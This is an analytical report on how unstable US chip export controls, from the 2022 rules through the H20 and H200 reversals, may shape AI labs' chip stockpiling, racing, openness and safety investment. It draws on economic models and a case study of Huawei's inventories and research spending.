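# How Unstable Compute Policy Affects AI Labs' Safety Investment and Openness

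## How governments control access to AI chips, and what labs must decide

Compute policy is the set of government rules on who may buy, rent or use advanced AI chips, or use the models built with them. The United States introduced the present system in October 2022, mainly to slow China's progress in AI, and has changed it many times since, sometimes reversing a decision within weeks. China's government has discouraged its companies from buying some of the American chips that US rules allow. AI labs, the companies that develop large models, have to order hardware and plan training runs while the rules are changing. Whether the controls are a good idea has had much more attention than whether their instability pushes labs to race, hoard chips, publish their models or cut safety work.

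### Compute and the companies that supply it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once.

In training, a developer sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by gradually adjusting them to fit data. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips must exchange results fast enough to work almost as one machine. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user. A single request needs little compute, but the total compute needed grows with every customer.

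A chip can be weak at training but good at inference. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes it as a version of the more powerful H100 with fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suits inference. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* notes that the first US controls covered chips for both purposes. Training and inference also overlap more than they used to, because much recent training works by trial and error. The model produces answers, which is inference, and a grader scores them, so a good inference chip is also useful for training.

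Very few companies can make AI hardware. Nvidia designs most of the AI chips on the open market, with AMD a distant second, and both rely on factories in Taiwan. The Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years of practice to run well. Programmers have also spent more than a decade writing software for Nvidia's chips. *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that wants tighter controls, lists memory, advanced packaging (joining several chips into one unit) and logic chips as the components on which China's ability to catch up depends.

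This concentration makes control practical. The US government can regulate most of the world's advanced chips through a handful of firms. It can reach the foreign firms among them because its rules also cover some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment.

### The tools

The basic tool is an export control, a rule that requires a government licence before an item goes to a foreign country or person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. A licence requirement can amount to a ban or a delay, depending on how officials review applications. They nearly always refuse under a "presumption of denial", but may approve under case-by-case review. In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority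 for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The chip still needed a licence after the change, but the odds of getting one were different.

BIS uses performance thresholds to decide which chips need a licence. Since 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The main threshold BIS set that year is 4,800. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, while an H20 scores about 2,400. Designers aim just below whatever threshold exists. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia slowed the links between its chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS extended its controls to those chips a year later, and Nvidia brought out the H20.

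The Entity List restricts exports by buyer rather than by product. It names organisations that cannot receive controlled items without a licence, and BIS added 140 of them in December 2024. Its weakness, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that it covers only the firms and subsidiaries it names, so unlisted companies can keep buying and can help listed ones.

Since August 2025 the US government has also charged for access to chips. It approved H20 sales on condition that it receive 15% of the proceeds. For the H200 it set a 25% charge, which it collects as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. The legality of these charges is doubtful, and labs planning around H200 supply have to take that into account too. The Congressional Research Service notes that the export control statute forbids fees in connection with licences and that the Constitution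 forbids taxes on exports. It adds that chip companies have little reason to sue, since they could win in court and lose their licences as a result.

Chip sales to China also depend on Beijing's consent. Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 soon after Washington allowed its export, and effectively blacklisted another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D. Energy Daily reports that Beijing barred Chinese firms from buying the H20, which steered them towards domestic chips. But the antitrust terms China set for Nvidia in 2020 require the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of GPUs.

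In 2026 the controls spread beyond the sale of chips. Washington restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of the US lab Anthropic. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* interprets this as a sign that export controls now extend to AI systems themselves. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended controls to rented computing, with a rule on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the existing limits.

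### What changed, and how quickly

The table lists the main changes. Notice is the time between the government's announcement and the date companies had to comply. A dash means this time is not established.

| Date | Change | Notice given | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences for A100- and H100-class chips going to China | Two weeks for chips | Still the core of the system; BIS redrew the thresholds after a year |
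| October 2023 | New thresholds catch the A800 and H800 | One month, cut to six days for Nvidia | In force, with exceptions since January 2026 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory; 140 additions to the Entity List | None for some parts, about four weeks for others | Broadly in force |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing of chips and some model weights | Four months | Never enforced; BIS dropped it in May 2025 and formally removed most of it in November 2026 |
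| April 2025 | Licence requirement stops H20 sales to China | None | About three months |
| May 2025 | Licence requirement for chip-design software going to China | None | About five weeks |
| July–August 2025 | US allows the H20 again, for 15% of proceeds | None needed | Beijing was urging firms to avoid the chip by mid-August |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25% tariff | Two days from the rule's release; about five weeks from the president's announcement | In force, though Nvidia had stopped shipping by mid-November |
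| June 2026 | US restricts foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models | — | 18 days |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in overseas data centres that provide large-scale compute to Chinese companies | Four days; 90 days for existing services | In force since 19 November |

The 2025 entries come mostly from the Congressional Research Service's chronology. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) dates the H200 rule's release to 13 January, two days before the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the November timetable.

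The rule with the longest notice in the table never applied. The H20 and design-software controls came with no notice and were gone within months. The US government has kept China from buying Nvidia's very best chips throughout, so most of the instability has concerned which second-best chips Chinese companies may buy at a given time. Those are also the chips these companies have to base their plans on.

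### Whether Congress has passed stricter controls

As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to passing new chip measures but had not yet done so. Supporters had been trying since July to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, called this an escalation of the technology rivalry. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to include them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, but congressional leaders had not yet released the text and both chambers still had to vote.

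The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. An earlier draft said two years, according to a July newsletter that Senator Banks's office (2026) reposted. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines.

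An earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, failed at this stage in December 2025, when lawmakers left it out of the previous defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) described the omission as a lobbying win for Nvidia.

### Strictness and volatility

Strictness is how much a rule forbids at a given time, and volatility is how often and how unpredictably the rules change. Suppose a lab wants to buy 1,000 chips every quarter. Under a permanent ban it gets none, but because it knows this in advance, it can put its money into domestic chips or smaller models.

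Suppose instead that the government allows sales in the first and third quarters and bans them in the second and fourth, each time without warning. The lab can buy at least 2,000 chips over the year, so this policy is less strict than the ban. But in January the lab cannot tell whether it will have hardware for a training run planned for the autumn, and it has good reason to order double whenever sales are open. If the government had announced in January that sales would stay open until the end of June and then close, its policy would be equally strict over the year but barely volatile.

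The closest real case is the H20, which Washington banned in April 2025 and allowed again a few months later. In December it said it would also permit the far more powerful H200. Lawfare describes the reversals as a break with the long-standing American position that national security controls are not negotiable. US policy became less strict but more volatile over those nine months, so if Chinese firms rushed to buy chips as the rules loosened, strictness alone is a poor explanation for the rush.

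Analysts differ on how unpredictable the system has been. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent US policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says it leaves supply-chain partners deeply uncertain even about the short term. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see a clear long-term trend towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". These views can both be right. A Chinese lab could have guessed in 2022 that its access would narrow over the decade without knowing what it could buy the next spring. That guess would have been enough to justify investing in domestic chips, but not to schedule a training run.

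This makes it harder to interpret stockpiling, which means buying more chips than a company needs now because a later rule may block purchases. A firm may be responding to expected strictness, if it is sure a ban is coming, or to volatility, if it can't predict the rules, and the two look alike from outside. Longer notice helps everyone plan, but the Congressional Research Service warns that early signs of a coming control, together with temporary licences after it starts, may give Chinese firms time to stockpile.

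The bills before Congress would change both how strict and how predictable chip controls are. For any chip it covers, an 18-month statutory ban is stricter than case-by-case licensing and harder for a president to reverse during a trade negotiation. The 30-day review would let a second body block other sales, and nobody knows what rules would apply after the ban expires.

### Four decisions, and what would count as evidence

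Compute policy most directly affects labs' decisions about how many chips to buy or rent, when, and from whom. Orders, inventories and company filings document these decisions fairly well.

Racing means speeding up capability work, with some loss of caution, to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one. Shorter gaps between releases are a sign of racing only if the lab also cut back on something else, such as the weeks it spends testing a model before launch.

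A lab also chooses whether to publish its model's weights, which lets anyone download and run the model. The wording of a rule can affect this choice. The Diffusion Rule covered the weights of some closed models but exempted published ones, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that this gave countries with restricted access a reason to favour open models. A shortage of chips may also encourage labs to publish, since a lab without enough chips to serve its users can let others run the model on theirs. FDD Action puts Chinese models' share of worldwide AI usage at about 1% in 2025 and 30% in 2026.

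Safety investment is the staff, compute and testing that a lab devotes to making its models less likely to cause harm, along with the delays it accepts for that purpose. It is the hardest of the four to observe because labs seldom publish the figures, and outsiders may not notice a cut for months.

Three kinds of evidence can connect a change in one of these decisions to a change in policy. The first is timing: the lab's behaviour should shift after the rule changes, or after credible news that it will, with a plausible delay. Chip orders can move within days, but a model released a week after a new rule is not a result of it. Timing can't identify the cause when several things happen together. The rule on overseas data centres took effect in the same week of November 2026 that Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200-family chips to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI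 chips to China* (2026) reports that the company gave no reason. A Chinese lab that slowed down that winter could have been reacting to the government or to Nvidia.

Comparing the restricted lab with labs that the rule did not affect helps with this. If the time between major releases grows from four months to eight at a restricted lab, and from four to five at similar unrestricted labs, the rule can account for at most three of the four extra months. Suitable labs are hard to find because perhaps a dozen matter, they watch each other closely, and a rule that slows a Chinese lab may also change what its American rivals do.

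The reasons people gave at the time are also evidence. A founder who blames chip controls for a delay may be right, but may also be lobbying or excusing a weak model. A statement deserves more weight if it was made before the result was known, if a false statement would carry a legal penalty (as in a stock-exchange filing), or if it is awkward for the speaker. An explanation that first appears a year later, after people have come to accept export controls as the cause, deserves very little weight.

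## What economic models predict when access is uncertain

A lab that may lose its chip supply next year has to decide what to build and buy now. Economists studied decisions like this long before AI, usually for factories, oil or tariffs. In their models, uncertainty is a reason to delay commitments that are hard to undo, but also to buy anything that may soon be unavailable. The effect on safety work is less clear, because the economists who have modelled safety work assume that labs know how much compute they can get.

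### Waiting before building

Suppose a lab can build a data centre for 100 (the numbers are illustrative and the units arbitrary). The data centre returns 160 if the lab keeps its access to chips and 60 if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, and the lab will find out which one occurs in a year. Building now returns 110 on average, a gain of 10 after the cost of construction.

The lab could instead wait a year and build only if access lasts. It would have a 50% chance of making 60 and would otherwise lose nothing. With a 10% discount for the delay, that is worth 0.5 × 60 / 1.1, or about 27. So the lab should wait, even though building now is profitable.

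Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open its option value. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a rule for when to stop waiting. A firm should make an irreversible investment only if delay would cost more than the chance that the investment proves a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example, a one-in-two chance of losing 40 gives an expected loss of 20, or about 18 in today's money. Delay costs only about 0.9, because a profit of 10 arrives a year late.

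Option value can be large. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, simulated projects whose costs and benefits both change unpredictably, and found that a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, argued for replacing the orthodox theory of investment with one based on options.

Volatility and strictness affect the lab's decision differently. If the data centre were certain to return 110, building now would be worth 10 and waiting about 9, so the lab would build. If it could return either 210 or 10, with the same average of 110, building now would still be worth 10 but waiting would be worth 50, so the lab would wait. A strict and permanent ban would make the return 60 for certain, and the lab would drop the project rather than postpone it.

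Waiting helps the lab only if it learns something in the meantime. Bernanke points out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. If the lab expects the odds to be just as even next year as they are now, waiting is worth 10 / 1.1, or about 9, so it may as well build. This is a reason to doubt the common view that unstable rules freeze investment. A lab has good reason to wait for the result of a pending vote in Congress, but much less reason to wait when the government changes its mind every few months with no end in sight.

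In Bernanke's example, a country that imports energy faces a new cartel of exporters and doesn't know how long the cartel will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, build machines that save it, or hold on to their money. Investment can collapse, even though machines seem to return more than idle money in every period, because an investor who builds now may end up with the wrong kind of machine. A Chinese lab choosing between a data centre designed for Nvidia chips and one designed for domestic chips has a similar problem.

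The argument depends on investments being hard to reverse. If the lab could get 95 instead of 60 by leasing out its data centre when its access ended, building now would be worth 27.5, slightly more than waiting. Chips are easier to resell than a half-finished building with its own power supply, so uncertainty should delay construction more than chip purchases.

A close rival also makes waiting less attractive. Suppose a year's delay lets a competitor win some of the lab's customers, cutting the data centre's return from 160 to 122 even if access lasts. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 22 / 1.1 = 10, the same as building now. If delay would reduce the return any further, the lab should build before it knows what the rules will be.

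### Research spending when politics is uncertain

Most of an AI lab's work is research, which may not follow the same rule as construction. Firms can't recover researchers' salaries if a project fails, which is a reason for caution. But research projects take years, so a firm that starts late also finishes late. Some of the uncertainty is also about whether the idea works, and firms can't find that out by waiting.

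Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2015) tested this in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, using elections for state governor in the United States between 1976 and 2013. Governors influence taxes and regulation, and the law sets the election dates, so firms' plans can't affect the timing. States vote in different years, so the economists could compare firms facing an election with firms that weren't. Firms' research spending as a share of their assets was on average 4.6% higher in election years, which would take a firm from, say, 5% of assets to 5.23%.

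Several of their checks support the political explanation. The rise came mainly from hotly contested elections and disappeared in the years after the vote. It was even larger where term limits stopped the governor from running again, which suggests that it wasn't caused by governors boosting the local economy to win re-election. In the journal version, Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024) use close elections and find a stronger effect in high-tech and politically sensitive industries. They contrast the rise with earlier findings that political uncertainty reduced spending on buildings and equipment.

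One explanation they discuss is that firms fear a competitor will act first. They cite a model by the economist Helen Weeds in which firms competing on research invest early if the benefit of beating a rival exceeds the option value of delay. They found a stronger effect among firms that faced more competition, which is consistent with this explanation.

By contrast, studies of German manufacturers found that firms spent less on research when sales of new products were uncertain, according to *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*. *Uncertainty and the Dynamics of R&D* (2007) describes a "caution-effect" in which uncertainty makes research budgets respond more slowly to business conditions, so firms expand or cut research less than they otherwise would. AI labs have been expanding very fast, so on this view uncertainty should slow them down. Keum (2020) says that uncertainty's effect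 on innovation is still disputed, unlike its effect on other investment.

HKUST (2018), a university in Hong Kong, summarised a model in which uncertainty about policy matters more for innovation than the policy itself when neither political party is clearly better at promoting innovation, and less when one party is. By analogy, instability should matter most when the possible chip rules are about equally good for a lab, which is rarely true of a choice between a ban and open sales.

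I would put limited weight on the governor elections as a guide to AI labs, given how mild the uncertainty was. 

A new governor may change a firm's taxes but is unlikely to cut off its main input. Total research spending also doesn't show how a lab divides its research between making models more capable and making them safer.

### Buying early

Fear of losing access to chips can delay data centre construction, because a half-built data centre loses value if access ends. It can also lead labs to buy chips sooner, because chips already in stock would become harder to replace.

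Let c be the price of a chip, v its value to the buyer if a ban comes, h the cost of holding it until the buyer needs it, and p the chance of a ban before then. The holding cost includes interest, storage and the loss of value as newer chips come out. A firm that buys now pays h whatever happens. A firm that waits saves h, but if the ban comes it loses the profit it would have made on the chip, v − c. So buying early pays if

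h < p(v − c).

Suppose the chip costs $12,000, is worth $20,000, and costs $3,000 to hold. The firm would lose $8,000 of profit if it waited and the ban came, so it should buy early if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 3,000 / 8,000, or 37.5%. If scarcity would raise the chip's value to $27,000, the threshold falls to 20%. If the firm could instead make $3,000 of profit from a domestic substitute during a ban, it would lose only $5,000 by waiting, and the threshold rises to 60%.

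The number of chips a firm should buy depends on how long the ban might last. A firm that uses 1,000 chips a quarter and expects sales to reopen after six months needs 2,000 extra chips to cover the gap. If it thinks the ban will be permanent, it may want as many as it can pay for and use before they become obsolete.

The rule applies most strongly when p is 100%, where no uncertainty is left, so a single burst of buying is weak evidence of volatility. Repeated bursts each time sales reopen would be better evidence, because a firm facing one permanent ban has only one chance to stock up.

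Firms bought ahead of possible tariffs on Chinese goods. Before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, the United States decided every year whether to keep its normal tariff rates on Chinese imports or let the rates rise sharply. *Taking Stock of Trade Policy Uncertainty* (Alessandria, Khan and Khederlarian, 2024) used monthly trade data and found that imports rose before these decisions and fell once the government renewed the normal rates. The swing from peak to trough was 62% of the possible tariff change, so imports of a product whose tariff might rise by 30 percentage points would swing by roughly 19%.

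Alessandria and colleagues estimate that the firms saw only about a 3.2% risk of a tariff increase each year. With a possible tariff of 30%, that risk justifies spending about 1% of a product's price on stocking it early. That is a plausible holding cost for goods that importers bring forward by a few weeks. In the chip example, the same risk would justify a holding cost of only $256, far less than $3,000.

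The importers also knew roughly when the decision would come, so they could stock up just beforehand. Firms that fear a chip control imposed without notice have to carry spare chips all the time, which is more expensive. Their stocks should therefore be permanently larger, without a spike in orders before each decision.

Volatile supply can justify such a stock even when supply is adequate on average. *The Cost of Delivery Delays* (2025) models ordinary manufacturers that must order foreign inputs before they know how long delivery will take or how much customers will want. They hold inventories as insurance against both uncertainties and can also use a domestic input. The same reasoning applies if the interruption comes from a suspended export licence instead of slow delivery. A lab that needs 1,000 chips a quarter has no use for spares if exactly 1,000 always arrive. If either 2,000 or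 none arrive, with equal probability, the average is the same, but the lab will run short unless it keeps some in reserve.

### Safety when compute becomes more expensive

Chips that a lab can't easily buy are, in effect, more expensive chips. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled what a higher price does to safety. Labs in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to rivals raises a lab's chance of winning a prize, and a disaster at any lab costs all of them. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

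s = A · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

p = B · Xp^β

Here p is the performance of the lab's model (no longer the chance of a ban), and s is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance. Xs and Xp are the compute spent on safety and on performance. A and B are constants for how productive that spending is, and α and β are how quickly the results grow with more compute. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder a model is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If safety spending stays the same, doubling performance cuts the odds of safety by 75% at θ = 2, but by only about 30% at θ = 0.5.

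When compute becomes more expensive, labs buy less of it for both purposes. Less safety research makes a disaster more likely, but a weaker model is easier to make safe. Suppose a lab halves both Xs and Xp. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that this multiplies s by 0.5^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, s is multiplied by 1.41, which would raise an 80% chance of avoiding disaster to 85%. If θ is 0.5 instead, s is multiplied by 0.84, and the chance would fall from 80% to 77%.

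Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition holds when identical labs compete in choosing their spending. A higher price of compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β. They checked this by solving the model numerically at many settings, which they acknowledge is not a proof. They also note that there is much less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. Without a good measurement of θ, even the direction of the effect for real labs is uncertain.

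Export controls raise the price of compute for some labs and not others. Jensen and colleagues model a related case, in which one lab receives a subsidy. A large enough subsidy makes the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because the other labs can no longer compete and the subsidised lab can spend its cheap compute on safety. A smaller subsidy can make disaster more likely. Export controls also change labs' relative costs, so it seems reasonable to expect similar effects from them, although the model does not cover bans.

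*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) details an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that centers on the size of the leader's advantage. When labs know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is its lead over the nearest rival divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is how bad a lab considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8.

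Although the model was not built for this purpose, its formula allows a rough estimate of how volatility might affect safety. Suppose changes in chip rules make the lead either 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability, instead of a steady 0.4. Safety is then either 0.4 or 1, which averages 0.7 instead of 0.8. The average falls because the leader is already fully safe at a lead of 0.5, so a larger lead adds no safety, while a smaller one reduces it. If the lead always stayed below 0.5, swings around the same average lead would not change average safety.

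Sudden changes may also matter because labs can cut some things faster than others. For example, a lab that expects 100 units of compute might commit 70 to a training run, 20 to paying customers and 10 to safety testing. If a new rule then leaves it with 95, and it can't stop the training run or turn away customers, safety testing loses half its compute. With a few months' notice, the lab could have cut everything by 5%. None of the economic models here includes this effect. However, a delayed training run could help safety by giving researchers more time to study existing AI models.

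### Racing for a head start

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster labs develop AI when they compete than under a common rule. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

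In the model, the racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe during that time. A common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 6%. Going slower is safer because safety knowledge builds up over time and protects every later system. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later stage by nearly two-thirds.

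The labs race anyway because each one bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Gan calculates how much an extra month would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

V is the reduction in cumulative hazard, a running total of danger, from one more month of delay. N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. The prize makes up a share π of the labs' total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ of 0.075 and π of one half, the result is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, no lab can gain on another, all the labs' risk counts, and the result is r, or 0.25%.

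In Gan's model, requiring every lab to spend 25% of its compute on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75.0% to 53.6%. The racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. When the same safety share is combined with a common rule on speed, the probability of catastrophe is 4.1%.

Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the US president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. In the model, it may reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it doesn't slow the race, since labs gain as much from speeding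 up as before. If only one lab pledged to slow down, this would reduce risk by only 27% as much as a common rule at the same pace.

Open publication does much better. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would add to a danger it fully shared. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that real releases fall short of this because they come late, leave out private research and also reach foreign rivals. Published weights fall even further short, because they let others run a model without necessarily revealing how to build a better one.

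These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The 18 months is therefore an input, and the 69 months is the result. Other assumptions include the 5% safety share, the size of the prize and compute that doubles every six months.

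The results are also sensitive to some of these choices. If full-speed development carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs choose the assumed 50%. On the 69-month path, labs spend just 0.06% of their compute on capability research, which is close to stopping altogether. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would still leave a 47% probability of catastrophe.

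Chip policy could enter this model through the number of labs or the value of a head start (κ). With two labs instead of three, each spends 11% of its compute on capability research and the risk falls to 53%, so a strict control that removed a competitor would slow the race. Unstable rules might raise κ, because a head start is worth more to a lab that believes its rivals could lose their chips before they catch up. Doubling κ raises capability research to 95% of compute and the risk to 81%. This effect of unstable rules is a guess, and they could instead lower κ, since the leader might be the one to lose its chips.

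### The missing model of volatility

Neither of these safety models covers volatility. In Jensen and colleagues' model, compute has a known price and labs choose their spending once. In Gan's model, labs decide how to use compute, but their supply grows smoothly and is never taken away. Changing the price in the first model or the growth rate in the second would show the effect of tighter supply, but not of unpredictable supply.

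Several related models include uncertainty, but not about access to compute. Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models uncertainty about how productive safety research will be. Another companion, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), deals with restraint between countries and again assumes a steadily growing stock of compute. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a variable for uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It argues that certainty might encourage a confident leader to race, while uncertainty leaves neither side sure of winning. If that carried over to chip access, volatility could make some leaders more cautious.

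*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives reason to doubt that competition always damages safety. Tsoy models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, and considers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes. Competition generally leads those businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because accidents cost them money. The supplier may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. The analysis does not consider chip access.

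*The Cost of Delivery Delays* comes closest, but it includes only unpredictable supply, not safety or a race. In a model that combined all three, labs would have to commit to training runs before they knew their supply, and then choose what to cut. Until someone builds one, predictions about how volatility affects safety must be pieced together from the results of models made for other purposes.

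### Predictions the cases can test

The table compares strict rules that labs expect to last with looser rules that keep changing. The predictions about buildings and chip purchases have the most theory behind them, while those about safety are much more tentative.

| Decision | Strict, stable rules | Looser, volatile rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Labs drop projects that need banned chips and design new ones for domestic chips | Labs pause before a decision with a known date, then build if it goes their way |
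| Chip purchases | One rush if the government gives notice, then none | A rush each time sales reopen, and larger spare stocks throughout |
| Capability work | Restricted labs slow down; leaders ease off only if their lead becomes large | Labs with close rivals start projects early, before they know the rules |
| Safety investment | Changes gradually with the compute budget | Falls by a larger share than compute after a cut without notice, and recovers when supply does |

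Some findings would count against volatility as an explanation. If Chinese firms bought no more chips when sales reopened than they had before the ban, fear of another closure can't have mattered much. If a lab cut safety testing while its chip supply was secure, or sped up its releases just as much as rivals whose access never changed, the cause was probably something else, perhaps competition for customers.

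Publication is harder to predict. Gan's model implies that labs that share their findings quickly have less to gain from racing, but it doesn't explain why a lab would choose to share them. A chip shortage could push a lab to publish under either a lasting ban or volatile rules. Under a lasting ban, the lab has reason to keep publishing, but under volatile rules it should become less open when it can get enough chips to serve customers itself.

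## Huawei and other sanctioned firms since 2019

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, has been under strict US export controls for longer than any AI lab. It is unlisted and employee-owned but publishes audited accounts, so outsiders can follow its response year by year. For the first 15 months, it could not tell how much access to US technology it would keep. After that, the rules were far stricter but changed less, which gives some basis for separating the effects of uncertainty from those of strictness.

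### From temporary licences to a near-total ban

Huawei had reason to expect US restrictions. In April 2018 the US government banned American sales to ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, and ZTE stopped most of its operations within weeks. The government lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

On 15 May 2019 the Commerce Department announced that it was putting Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, and the listing took effect the next day. Applications for licences to sell to Huawei faced a presumption of denial. On 20 May the department issued a 90-day temporary licence for some dealings that kept existing networks and phones working. It extended the licence five times, for between six weeks and three months at a time, and let it lapse in August 2020.

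The temporary licence didn't cover parts for new products, but Huawei could still buy many of those parts outside the United States. For instance, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept making chips that Huawei had designed, because the chips contained too little American content for the rule to apply.

BIS closed that route in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software, giving factories 120 days to deliver orders already in production. In August it extended them to almost any chip made with American technology, whoever had designed it. Officials later licensed some sales of older types of chip, then revoked several of those licences in 2024. Huawei never regained general access to foreign factories.

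After Huawei, the United States added the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek to its Entity List in October 2019, and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in December 2020.

### Larger stocks

The table shows Huawei's accounts in billions of yuan (a billion yuan was about $137 million at the end of 2024). Most of the figures come from Huawei's *Annual Report 2019*, *Annual Report 2021* and *2024 Annual Report*. The research figure for 2022 is from its *Corporate Fact Sheet* (2023), and the 2025 results are from a press release (Huawei, 2026). A dash marks a missing figure.

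| Year | Revenue | Research and development | Research as share of revenue | Inventories at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 101.5 | 14.1% | 96.5 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15.3% | 167.4 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 15.9% | 167.7 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22.4% | 161.3 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25.1% | — |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23.4% | 154.6 |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 20.8% | 179.1 |
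| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 21.8% | — |

Huawei's inventories rose by 73% in 2019, to 167 billion yuan, while its revenue rose by 19%. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan. Goods stayed in stock for 111 days on average, up from 77 the year before.

Only about a third of the increase was raw materials, and slightly more was finished goods. Finished phones protect a company against a later chip shortage, since the chips are already inside. But the phones may also have gone unsold, as Huawei's sales abroad suffered in 2019 after Google stopped supplying its apps for new models. The raw materials are better evidence of stockpiling, and they ended the year about 16 billion yuan higher than revenue growth alone would explain.

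A firm that stockpiles can also end up with the wrong parts, since a circuit board is of little use if one of its chips is no longer available. The simple model in the previous section left out this risk. In 2019 Huawei wrote off 3.8 billion yuan of materials and half-finished goods that it might no longer be able to use, compared with 5 million yuan in 2018. It linked the loss to a specific event, presumably the Entity List decision.

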